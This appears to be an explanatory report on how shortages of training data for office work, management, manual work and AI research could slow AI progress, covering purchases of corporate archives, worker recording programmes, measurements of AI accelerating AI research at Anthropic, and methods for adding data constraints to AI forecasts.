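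## Which kinds of work are hardest to collect data on?

AI systems are best at making their own practice tasks in programming, where much finished code is public and a computer can check a fix within minutes. Most other work lacks at least one of these advantages. How hard it is to collect data on a job depends mainly on whether the work leaves a digital record, whether anyone can check that it succeeded, how long the outcome takes to appear, and who owns the record.

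| Work | Digital record | Can anyone check success? | Wait for the outcome | Who owns the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nearly complete | Often, by running tests | Minutes | Much of it is public |
| Office work | Files and messages, but few of the steps between them | Partly, with an expert's help | Hours to months | The employer |
| Research judgement | The experiments people ran, seldom the ones they rejected | Experts often disagree | Months to years | Labs and universities |
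| Management | Messages and minutes, but few of the real reasons | Rarely, because so much else affects the result | Months to years | The employer, which keeps it confidential |
| Manual work | Almost none until someone films it | Often, by looking | Seconds to days | Whoever does the filming |

These are rough judgements, and each row covers a wide range of jobs, but the contrast between coding and the rest is fairly clear. Garrett Lord runs Handshake, a student recruitment platform that now also sells expert data to AI companies. Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026) draws on an interview with him and points out that most occupations have no equivalent of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. A petroleum engineer, for example, decides what to do next by combining readings from the well, old files and specialist software, and hardly any of that reasoning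 reaches the public internet.

Manual work and management are hard to collect data on for different reasons. A warehouse worker leaves almost no digital record of packing a box, but a camera can make one, and anyone can see whether the box is packed properly. A manager leaves thousands of messages, but it may take two years to find out whether a reorganisation was a good idea, and by then competitors and luck will have affected the result too. A developer can pay for cameras but can't shorten that wait, so research judgement and management are probably the hardest of the five.

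### What happens when results take six months

Suppose a model advises companies on which markets to enter, and the companies can tell from sales figures six months later whether the advice was good. The model can learn from its results only twice a year, so if it needs 100 rounds of feedback, training takes 50 years.

| Wait for the result | Rounds per year | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 53,000 | 17 hours |
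| 1 day | 365 | 100 days |
| 1 week | 52 | 2 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 50 years |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 500 years |

With more compute, the model could advise 10,000 companies at once instead of ten, if that many were willing to follow its advice. The developer would learn more reliably which advice worked, but would still wait six months for the results. The developer could also start advising a new group of companies every week. After the first six months, results would arrive weekly, but each set would test the model as it was six months earlier, so any strategies it had learned since then would still be untested.

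Nobody knows how many rounds such work requires. A model that already gives sensible advice might need only a few.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, relies on an AI coder that can work reliably on projects lasting months. The essay *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that developers lack suitable records of such projects to train one, and suggests a delay of years or even decades. The missing records matter much less if a model can learn the stages of a project separately, as in Karnofsky's example of writing an essay one sentence at a time.

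Developers can also avoid some of the wait, for example by grading the work before the outcome is known. Forethought notes that a model in RL may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single reward, so grading each step would produce far more feedback from the same task. An experienced manager could grade the market research, the budget and the launch plan within a week. But the model would then learn what that manager believes leads to success. If the manager is wrong, the model will learn the same mistake, and a better strategy may get a low grade.

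A simulator can run through years of business in minutes. Simulation works well when people know the rules and can program them, as with an electronic circuit. But customers in a simulated market behave only as its designers expect, so a model trained there may become very good at selling to them without learning to sell to real customers.

Historical cases already have outcomes, so a developer could show the model everything an airline knew in March 2019, ask what it would do next, and compare its answer with what happened. However, history shows only the consequences of the decision the airline made. If the model recommends something else, there is no outcome to grade it by. The model may also have learned the outcome in pretraining. Even when the model agrees with the airline's decision, a single outcome is a noisy grade, because an airline that expanded in 2019 looks foolish only because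 of a pandemic that good business judgement wouldn't have predicted.

### What AI companies are collecting

The most direct way to get data on office work is to pay people who do it. Press reports cited by Forethought describe an OpenAI project called Mercury, which paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. According to Huxiu, Handshake's AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, and it pays 60% to 70% of that to its experts.

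Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor claims to pay out more than $2 million a day. Industry rates typically run from $20 to $200 an hour. At an average of $100, Mercor would be buying 20,000 hours of work a day, or about ten years of full-time work. Over a year, that is roughly 3,650 years of work across all the occupations it covers. Much of this time goes into writing tasks and grading answers, so only part of it produces records of people doing their jobs.

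An employer can also record its own staff. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. It wanted examples of ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, which its models still did poorly. At first, employees couldn't opt out. Over 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, a Meta engineer discovered that staff across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still suspended in September. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

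Past work is another source of data. In early 2026, OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from current or previous jobs, along with the original request from a manager or client, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The companies preferred work that had taken hours or days. The request makes a good task and the finished file a reference answer, but they leave out the steps in between. Both may also belong to the contractor's employer. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential material first and gave them a tool to help, but lawyers warned that this relies heavily on each contractor to judge what is confidential.

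Companies that have closed are more willing than most to sell their data. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind down, began offering data sales as a regular service in April 2026. By October its platform had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its internal messages and documents.

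The best-known sale involves Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won an auction for the airline's internal data in August with a $10 million bid, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. Bomey (2026), *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, cites a court filing that lists about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, which works out at 1.7 cents per email or chat message. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) gives much higher totals from a later reading of the court file, 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, so the two sets of figures may count different things.

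For the same $10 million, Google could have bought about 10,000 training tasks at $1,000 each. Whether the archive is the better purchase depends on how much of it records complete pieces of work. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, a chat shows the engineers working out the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code history contains the repair. These records are much more useful together because they show how people solved the problem. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* reports that the company removing names from Spirit's data therefore has to preserve the links between emails, tickets and code changes. Infobae reports that Google can withdraw if this cleaning removes more than 8% of the data.

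The market is growing quickly. Protege, which brokers such data, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first seven or eight months of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社. But these prices reflect what buyers expect the data to be worth. No company has published a test comparing training on real workplace records with the alternatives, as Newsroom America notes. Archives from closed companies are also biased, because they mostly show how people worked at businesses that failed.

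Data from products is easiest to collect when users give feedback as part of their normal work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and programmers gave feedback by accepting or rejecting its suggestions. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step in about two hours. Comparable feedback on a model that suggests a company's next acquisition could take years, even with just as many users. AI companies also give up much of the data from business customers because, as Forethought puts it, their usual sales pitch is "we will never train on your data".

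### Filming physical work

The older public collections of data on physical work are much smaller than those companies have built since. Ego4D, a research project, recorded 3,670 hours of everyday activity using head-mounted cameras worn by 931 people. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration led by Google DeepMind, pooled more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded object manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week, a rate that would double the collection in about six months.

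Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that adding variety to a robot's training data helps more than adding hours. They gathered over 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places and with new objects followed roughly a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, further demonstrations in the same place added very little. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed at two simple tasks about 90% of the time in new surroundings.

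This is encouraging for developers, since a hundred people filming in a hundred kitchens can supply variety quickly. But each robot in the experiment learned one simple task. A plumber does many different tasks, often where a camera can't see their hands, and judges by touch whether a fitting is tight.

### Would 300 years of experience be enough?

Forethought argues that the world could gather the necessary data quickly if it wanted to. In its scenario, 1,000 volunteers per occupation would record for four months, producing a little over 300 years of experience in each occupation. That is about 670,000 hours of full-time work, more than twice what GEN-0 was trained on.

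O\*NET, the standard database of American occupations, covers about 1,000 jobs, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Recording 1,000 people in each job would take a million people and about 670 million hours. At Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, this would cost $100 billion. But most of them would be doing their normal jobs for their normal wages, so a bonus might be enough. A bonus of $15 an hour would bring the total to $10 billion, close to what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

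Recordings can accumulate quickly. If Meta's programme covered 10,000 employees during its two months, it collected nearly 1,700 years of experience. But those employees mostly do jobs that AI companies already know well.

The estimate assumes that an AI system will learn as efficiently as a person, but according to Forethought, today's models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. If a person needs three years to become good at a job, a model that needed 100,000 times as much experience would need 300,000 years of it, and the 1,000 volunteers would have to record for 300 years.

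That comparison is too pessimistic for a model that has already learned to read, calculate and use software during pretraining. In this example, 300 years of recordings is 100 times what the person needed, so the plan would work even if the learner were 100 times less efficient than a person. Forethought expects automated AI research to produce a learner at least that efficient, and doesn't propose using today's methods.

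When few people do a particular job, recording them yields less data, which leaves less room for error. A company may have only one person who negotiates with its main supplier, so four months of recordings would give the model only four months of experience.

The recordings also wouldn't show the whole of any project that took longer than four months. If the 1,000 people were researchers, the recordings would show some of them choosing a question and others publishing an answer, but never the same researcher doing both on a year-long project. Recruiting another 1,000 people wouldn't fix this. The developer would need volunteers to record for longer, or old records that cover the rest of each project.

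### Why would a company share its records?

A bank whose advantage lies in how its staff work has little reason to teach their methods to an AI system that its competitors can also buy. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (2025), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave Goldman Sachs as an example and said labs were hiring former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms because the firms wouldn't supply the data. Mercor profits from this arrangement, but companies also turn down direct offers. According to Cailian Press (财联社), the founder of Warmly, a start-up that had just agreed to a takeover, refused up to $300,000 from Mercor for its chats, code and meeting transcripts.

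That may have been too little. Brokers have offered other companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Forethought thinks AI companies could eventually pay much more. If a model trained on a firm's data can create value across a whole industry, its developer can offer the firm more than the firm's total expected profits, perhaps in shares.

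Firms may refuse to sell their data even when a deal would benefit everyone. Forethought gives an example with three companies that supply the sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese. Each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only the bread and butter companies sell, profits rise to $5, but the cheese company controls the one scarce input and takes $4. That leaves $1 for the other two, who used to make $2 between them, so no pair wants to sell first. A deal among all three is also unstable, because if they split the $9 equally, each gets $3, and any one of them could make $4 by staying out while the other two sell.

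Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. The cheese company's power depends on nobody else having similar data. If an AI company can hire its former employees or buy a bankrupt competitor's archive, the cheese company gains much less by holding out. Spirit had no business left to protect, and Google can learn a good deal about how other airlines work from Spirit's records. Such substitutes are least useful when a firm has unusual methods, such as a chipmaker whose processes nobody else has mastered.

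Another way to avoid the problem is an exclusive arrangement, in which the AI company trains a version of its model on one firm's records and only that firm can use it. The firm keeps its advantage, and its data can stay on its own computers. But what the model learns at one insurer doesn't help at the next, so the AI company has to repeat the work for each customer. The firm also has to trust the AI company to keep the agreement. Forethought expects competition to overcome most refusals, because once one firm in an industry automates its work, its competitors will struggle to keep refusing. This is plausible for retailers and software companies, but less so for a public hospital or a tax office, which won't lose customers to a faster competitor.

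### Employees, privacy and the law

Employees have their own reasons to object. Some Meta staff feared that the company would use the recordings to build their replacements, and two days after the programme's launch Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce. They also worried that the recordings would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

At Spirit, the flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and other airline unions and 121 members of Congress supported its demands. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that Google agreed to exclude medical records, drug tests, disciplinary files and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor check that the remaining data no longer identified anyone. The union then withdrew its objection. The dispute helped delay the sale by a few months and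 removed some records, but Google still got the rest. Resistance was more effective at Meta, whose employees still worked there. According to Infobae, the flight attendants' union now plans to demand data protection clauses in its contracts with other airlines, which would give employees a say before their company fails.

American law gives employees little control over the data their work produces. Employers generally only have to tell staff that they are being recorded, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. Under the terms of the messaging service Slack, the employer owns everything in its workspace, including employees' messages, according to Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack*.

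Europe is stricter. In heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, the labour law professor Valerio De Stefano argues that a programme like Meta's might breach EU data protection law. Italy explicitly forbids employers to log what their staff do. Forethought doubts that laws on customer data will be a strong barrier, since companies already store such data with cloud providers and AI can help redact it. But it expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. Developers can train on American records and sell the model in Europe, but it would have learned much less about procedures that exist only there, such as how a German company consults its works council before making people redundant.

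## Would data shortages stop AI from speeding up AI research?

Forethought's plan for teaching AI thousands of occupations within months depends on an AI that can learn with about as little practice as a person needs. Forethought expects AI systems to invent it by taking over AI research and then improving AI software faster and faster on roughly the same stock of chips. Forecasters call this process a software intelligence explosion.

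This makes AI research the most important case in the dispute over data. If a job takes a person three years to learn, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need only three years of recordings, which a hundred volunteers could produce in under two weeks. But if a lack of data keeps AI from taking over AI research, such an AI may be a long way off, and developers will have to keep collecting data one occupation at a time.

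Forethought describes four ways to build an AI that learns efficiently. Researchers could improve the algorithms that train models from scratch, though it isn't clear how much more efficient these have become so far. They could make models better at learning within a conversation, probably by letting them build up internal representations instead of written notes. They could have models turn a little real data into a lot of practice material. Or they could have huge numbers of AI researchers look for an entirely different approach.

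A method developed on coding and mathematics might still fail elsewhere. Forethought suggests testing methods on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems, and discarding those that don't transfer. People can learn algebra even though human brains didn't evolve for it, and AI companies can deliberately select for transfer. Success on these tests would be encouraging for most office work, but weaker evidence about work whose results take months to appear.

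### Could missing data delay the first step?

Forethought thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Whether it does depends mainly on how well reinforcement learning on some tasks improves performance on others. If practice at coding and mathematics also makes a model better at choosing experiments, companies need little else. Otherwise, they may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most of the separate tasks in AI research.

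Tom Reed told Transformer that AI research draws on many skills people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in researchers' heads, or depends on studies no one has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years.

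TSMC is a poor example for this stage, since a software intelligence explosion doesn't require new chip factories. AI companies can record their own researchers much more easily than TSMC's staff. Reed's point about missing studies is harder to answer, because very few people have ever invented a method as important as the transformer, so there is almost nothing to record. He also thinks an automated researcher would be weakest at inventing new paradigms.

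However, AI doesn't have to be good at every part of research for an explosion to begin. Forethought dates the start to the point when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AIs could reach that point despite serious weaknesses, because they work fast and a company can run many copies. People would keep doing the parts of research that have little data.

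Forethought guesses that people and AIs together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for the other half, ten times the labour makes software improve about three times as fast:

10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

AI as a whole would improve about twice as fast, because part of its progress comes from more hardware, which wouldn't speed up.

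A reader of the essay raised a problem with this sequence. A researcher's taste, their sense of which experiments are worth running, goes out of date as the field moves. Keeping it current means learning from a few recent examples, which today's models do badly. The explosion might therefore be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, and in that case the explosion couldn't be what produces efficient learning. Human researchers could supply the taste in the meantime, but the pace would then depend on how quickly they could make decisions.

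### Can AI improve without more data?

AI has improved while training data grew exponentially, and data can't keep growing like that for long, let alone faster. Forethought replies that data doesn't need to, because better software gets the same performance from less compute and less data. Researchers need more and more experiments to find these improvements, but they can reuse the data. A lab that tests a thousand changes to its training algorithm can train all thousand models on the same text.

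Some improvements help only in larger training runs. Forecasters describe the returns to research with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if r is below 1, each takes longer unless the supply of chips also grows.

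Forethought accepts that software might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which it classes as a compute bottleneck. This would halve r, so if r started below 2, it would fall below 1 and the explosion would fizzle out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more pessimistic and treats compute as about two thirds of the input to research. Only the remaining third, labour, would grow quickly during an explosion, which cuts the effective r to about a third, bringing it below 1.

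Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. A forecaster can therefore doubt that AI research will accelerate rapidly even if data is not a constraint.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may also have come from better data. Suppose efficiency triples every year, and better algorithms and better data contribute equally. Each then multiplies efficiency by √3, or about 1.7, a year. If the data stopped improving, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

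Forethought finds it quite plausible that much of the measured gain came from data, and says its earlier forecasts were too aggressive if data will be much harder to improve from now on. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter doubts a software-only explosion for a related reason. The reader expects labs to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI can automate its own research, and expects those environments to have helped them reach that point.

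*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data. One way would be to train four models with the same amount of compute, one for each pairing of old or new algorithm with old or new data. If the old algorithm matched most of the new one's results when trained on the new data, data would account for most of the improvement.

### What happens when AI outgrows human work?

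AI companies have so far improved their data mainly by getting closer to the best that people can do. They filtered out bad web pages, then hired bankers, doctors and programmers to demonstrate their work. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data companies can readily get from people. Such data includes an expert's demonstration of how to design an experiment, and an environment in which the model must rebuild complex software that people wrote.

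A model that is already better than the experts has little to gain from copying them. It needs examples better than anything people have produced, and people or machines have to create those examples.

One method relies on models doing better work when they think for longer. Suppose a model can design an excellent experiment after ten hours of reasoning but only a mediocre one after ten minutes. Its developer can collect thousands of the ten-hour designs and train the next model to produce designs that good in ten minutes. If the next model then spends ten hours on a design, the result may be better still. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It uses compute in place of human experts, and compute is scarce during a software intelligence explosion.

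RL can also go beyond human ability when a solution is easier to check than to find. An expert can build an environment around a problem that no person can solve, as long as a program can check the answer. Forethought therefore expects progress to get harder beyond human ability, but not to stop.

Checking an idea in AI research often means running an experiment, such as training a model with a new method to see whether it works. If the method helps only at large scale, the lab needs a large training run to test it, and even the richest labs can afford few of those. So part of the shortage of data on research judgement comes from a shortage of compute, and hiring more people to build environments wouldn't fix it.

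The effect of the ceiling may be small. Forethought notes that data has been approaching it for some time in many areas, and that software progress has plausibly not slowed there. But data has come closest to the ceiling in areas such as coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so continued progress there is weak evidence about research judgement.

### How would AI learn techniques that nobody has written about?

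Current models are competent with the transformer architecture because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If AI invented a better architecture, no such material would exist for it. A model that matched human researchers on transformers could fall behind them on its own invention. The same problem would arise with a new programming language, or with a new way of organising research that made old training environments obsolete. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax.

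Adding a few AI-written papers to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough to teach it the new technique, since today's models need examples of a concept used in many settings. The company could have its AIs write thousands of programs that use the technique, run them, and train the next model on the ones that work. But that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written material than from human writing. The company could also stick with techniques its models can already use, but that would rule out some promising lines of research.

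A company would take on the extra burden only for techniques whose benefits outweigh it. It might reject a design that is 10% better than the transformer but adopt one that is three times better. Companies would be most likely to reject small improvements that require unfamiliar ideas.

Human researchers also have little experience with a technique when it is new. An AI could read everything written about the technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once, so Forethought expects AI to eventually become much better than people at learning new techniques. AI's disadvantage with new techniques may already be smaller than the essay assumes. GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person, without any writing about them to study. Those games are far simpler than a new way of training neural networks, but the result shows that a model can learn some new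 rules from very little experience.

### Can progress slow down and still accelerate?

Forethought argues that both handicaps would slow AI research but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. If each stage took 50% longer, the first would last six months and the second a month and a half, so the second would still be much shorter.

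Whether this holds depends on how the handicap changes from one improvement to the next. Suppose three equal improvements would normally take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, so that each takes two thirds as long as the one before. The table shows these times multiplied by different handicaps.

| Handicap at each step | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 25 months |
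| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months | 38 months |
| 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 | 18 months | 14.4 months | 11.5 months | 44 months |
| 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 1.5, 3, 6 | 18 months | 24 months | 32 months | 74 months |

Progress can accelerate even as the handicap grows. In this example, the steps keep getting shorter as long as the handicap grows by less than 50% each time. At exactly 50%, every step takes 18 months, and above that progress slows down.

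Forethought argues that the handicap stays constant because AI has no superior human data to learn from at any step above the ceiling, which makes each step harder by about the same amount. Similarly, every new technique starts with no literature to learn from. The handicap could even shrink, because a more efficient learner needs fewer examples. The paradigm tax disappears once AI can master ideas that nobody has written about.

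This argument shows that AI loses the same thing at each step, but not that replacing it is equally hard each time. Human experts can help judge the first experiments that AI designs, but may be unable to judge later ones. Telling a very good training method from a slightly better one may take larger experiments, while the number of chips barely grows. Mistakes in one model's training material can also carry over to its successor. Any of these could make the handicap grow. Better AI would also be better at writing tests and finding mistakes, which would tend to shrink the handicap. No one has measured which effect is stronger.

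The handicap might also appear partway through. If AI reached the ceiling after the first step, the three steps would take 12, 12 and 8 months, so progress would stop accelerating for one step and then speed up again. Forethought also considers whether data might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The existing trend would then already include the slowdown, and progress might speed up more than expected after AI passes the ceiling. Forethought thinks a sudden change is more likely, because making better data from scratch is quite different from extracting what experts already know.

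Even a constant handicap can cause a long delay. In the table, a handicap of 1.5 adds just over a year. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. A doubling would add five months to its five-month example and about two years to the 25-month sequence.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

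AI has clearly become good at the engineering side of research. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But CORE-Bench doesn't test whether AI can choose the question, design the experiment or write the original code, since other researchers have already done all three.

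Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on internal work records, including Slack messages. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that work led by Claude at AL4 made up 26% of the total in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

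These figures show who carries out the work, but people still write the instructions that Claude follows. If there is too little data on research taste, people may still have to choose the questions even if Claude does nearly everything else. The absence of work at AL5 isn't good evidence of such a shortage, since a company may want people to supervise AI that could manage without them.

The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data on released and unreleased models. Its main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was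 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Lorica (2026) reports a tentative estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. But the estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other labs.

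In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If Anthropic's researchers are really that much more productive, it is unclear why progress has only doubled.

The gap can be explained without a data shortage. If labour accounts for half of software progress, as Forethought estimates, and compute for experiments accounts for the other half, 12 times the labour makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast and AI as a whole a little over twice as fast. The employees may also be overestimating the gain. The reported gain was only half as large a few months earlier, so the larger figure can't have applied for the whole year.

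Other parts of the job may also hold researchers back. A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, covers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double useful output. That half might include choosing experiments, for which training data is scarce, but it also includes meetings and waiting for results.

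METR looked directly for limits on data and saw no evidence that data, algorithms, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly limit further progress over the next 12 months, according to passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This counts against the view that a data shortage is about to stop AI from speeding up AI research. But METR wasn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

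Outsiders can't check the finding either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing what drives the speedup could help others go faster.

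The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, for which training material is easiest to make. Progress on them could double while models remained poor at choosing research questions. McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It's unclear from public evidence whether models lack examples of such work, the compute to test their ideas, or some other ability.

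Still, the speedup was larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

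Anthropic could learn more about the cause by giving some teams twice as much compute and others twice as much of its best researchers' time for choosing what the agents work on. If the extra compute helped much more, compute for experiments would be the tighter limit. If the extra guidance helped more, the agents would be short of research judgement, and the company would have a strong reason to collect data that teaches that judgement.

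## How should a forecast take data into account?

Forecasters have to give a date or a probability without waiting for experiments like these. They can estimate a probability from compute alone, then lower it to account for data. They can estimate one date for compute and another for data, and use the later one. Or they can extend a trend in what AI can do and assume there will be enough data to sustain it. Forecasters who agree on the facts can give dates years apart because they use different methods.

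### Multiplying two probabilities

The simplest method treats data as a second condition:

P(transformative AI by a given year) = P(enough compute by then) × P(enough data by then, given enough compute)

Cotra's caveat that missing datasets should lower her probabilities "by some amount" is a factor of this kind, but she doesn't give it a number. The table applies two made-up versions of the factor to her estimates. In one, the chance of having enough data is 80% in every year. In the other, it rises from 50% in 2030 to 80% in 2050 and 95% in 2100.

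| Year | Bio Anchors | With a constant data factor | With a rising data factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 2050 | 47% | 38% | 38% |
| 2100 | 78% | 62% | 74% |

The two versions give the same forecast for 2050 but make different assumptions about data. The constant factor implies a one-in-five chance that developers with enough compute in 2100 will still lack the data, even if they have had the compute for 60 years. That makes sense only if some of the data might be impossible to get. Someone who thinks data merely takes time to produce should use a rising factor.

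The factor also has to depend on when the compute arrives, since an earlier date leaves less time to produce the data. To set it, a forecaster needs to estimate how long the data would take to produce and when that work begins.

### Taking the later of two dates

If AI needs both inputs, it can't arrive until the slower one is ready:

arrival date = the later of the compute date and the data date

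data date = the year the data programme begins + the years it takes

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there will be enough compute in 2030 and that it takes eight years to collect the data, build the environments and test the graders.

| Data programme begins | Data ready | AI arrives | Delay due to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 | 2030 | None |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2032 | 2 years |
| 2027 | 2035 | 2035 | 5 years |
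| 2030 | 2038 | 2038 | 8 years |

Data delays transformative AI by two years if developers foresee the need and start work on data in 2024, but by eight if they start only in 2030, when they have the chips and can see that data is the obstacle. Effort shifts to the bottleneck in both cases, as Karnofsky expected. To keep a forecast date based on compute, he has to assume that effort shifts years before the bottleneck appears, or that the work goes quickly once it starts.

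Developers didn't wait for compute to become plentiful before working on data and environments, although they have some reason to wait, since extra data is of little use to a lab without the chips to train on it. In 2025 Anthropic was discussing a billion-dollar budget for environments, and a year later it was still short of chips. So for coding and office software, it seems more accurate to assume that developers start early. The trade in records of longer projects is newer. SimpleClosure made selling failed start-ups' data a regular service only in April 2026.

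Money can shorten some programmes. If twice the staff could do the work in half the time, an eight-year programme that began in 2030 would finish in 2034. But some of the work may have to wait for the new model, because builders calibrate tasks on the model they want to train. Suppose the last three years of work require a model that developers can't train before 2030. Builders who start in 2024 would finish the first five years of work in 2029, wait a year, and complete the rest in 2033. They would also finish in 2033 if they had started in 2020.

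Faster progress in chips can also make the data problem look worse than it is. If there is enough compute in 2027 instead of 2030, the programme that began in 2024 still ends in 2032. The delay due to data grows from two years to five, even though AI arrives no later than before.

Uncertainty about when compute and data will be ready pushes back the median date for having both. Suppose each is equally likely to be ready in 2028, 2030 or 2032, and the two dates are independent. The median for each is 2030, but the chance that both are ready by then is only 4 in 9 (⅔ × ⅔), so the median date for having both is 2032. The effect is smaller if the same investment boom pays for chips and data, because the two dates will then tend to be early or late together.

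This method is too rigid in treating each input as either sufficient or not, because a developer with spare chips can use them to generate tasks or to help a model learn more from the same text.

### Extending a trend

Other forecasters extend a trend in what AI can already do. A popular choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The calculation doesn't include data, but the scores already reflect whatever developers did to get it.

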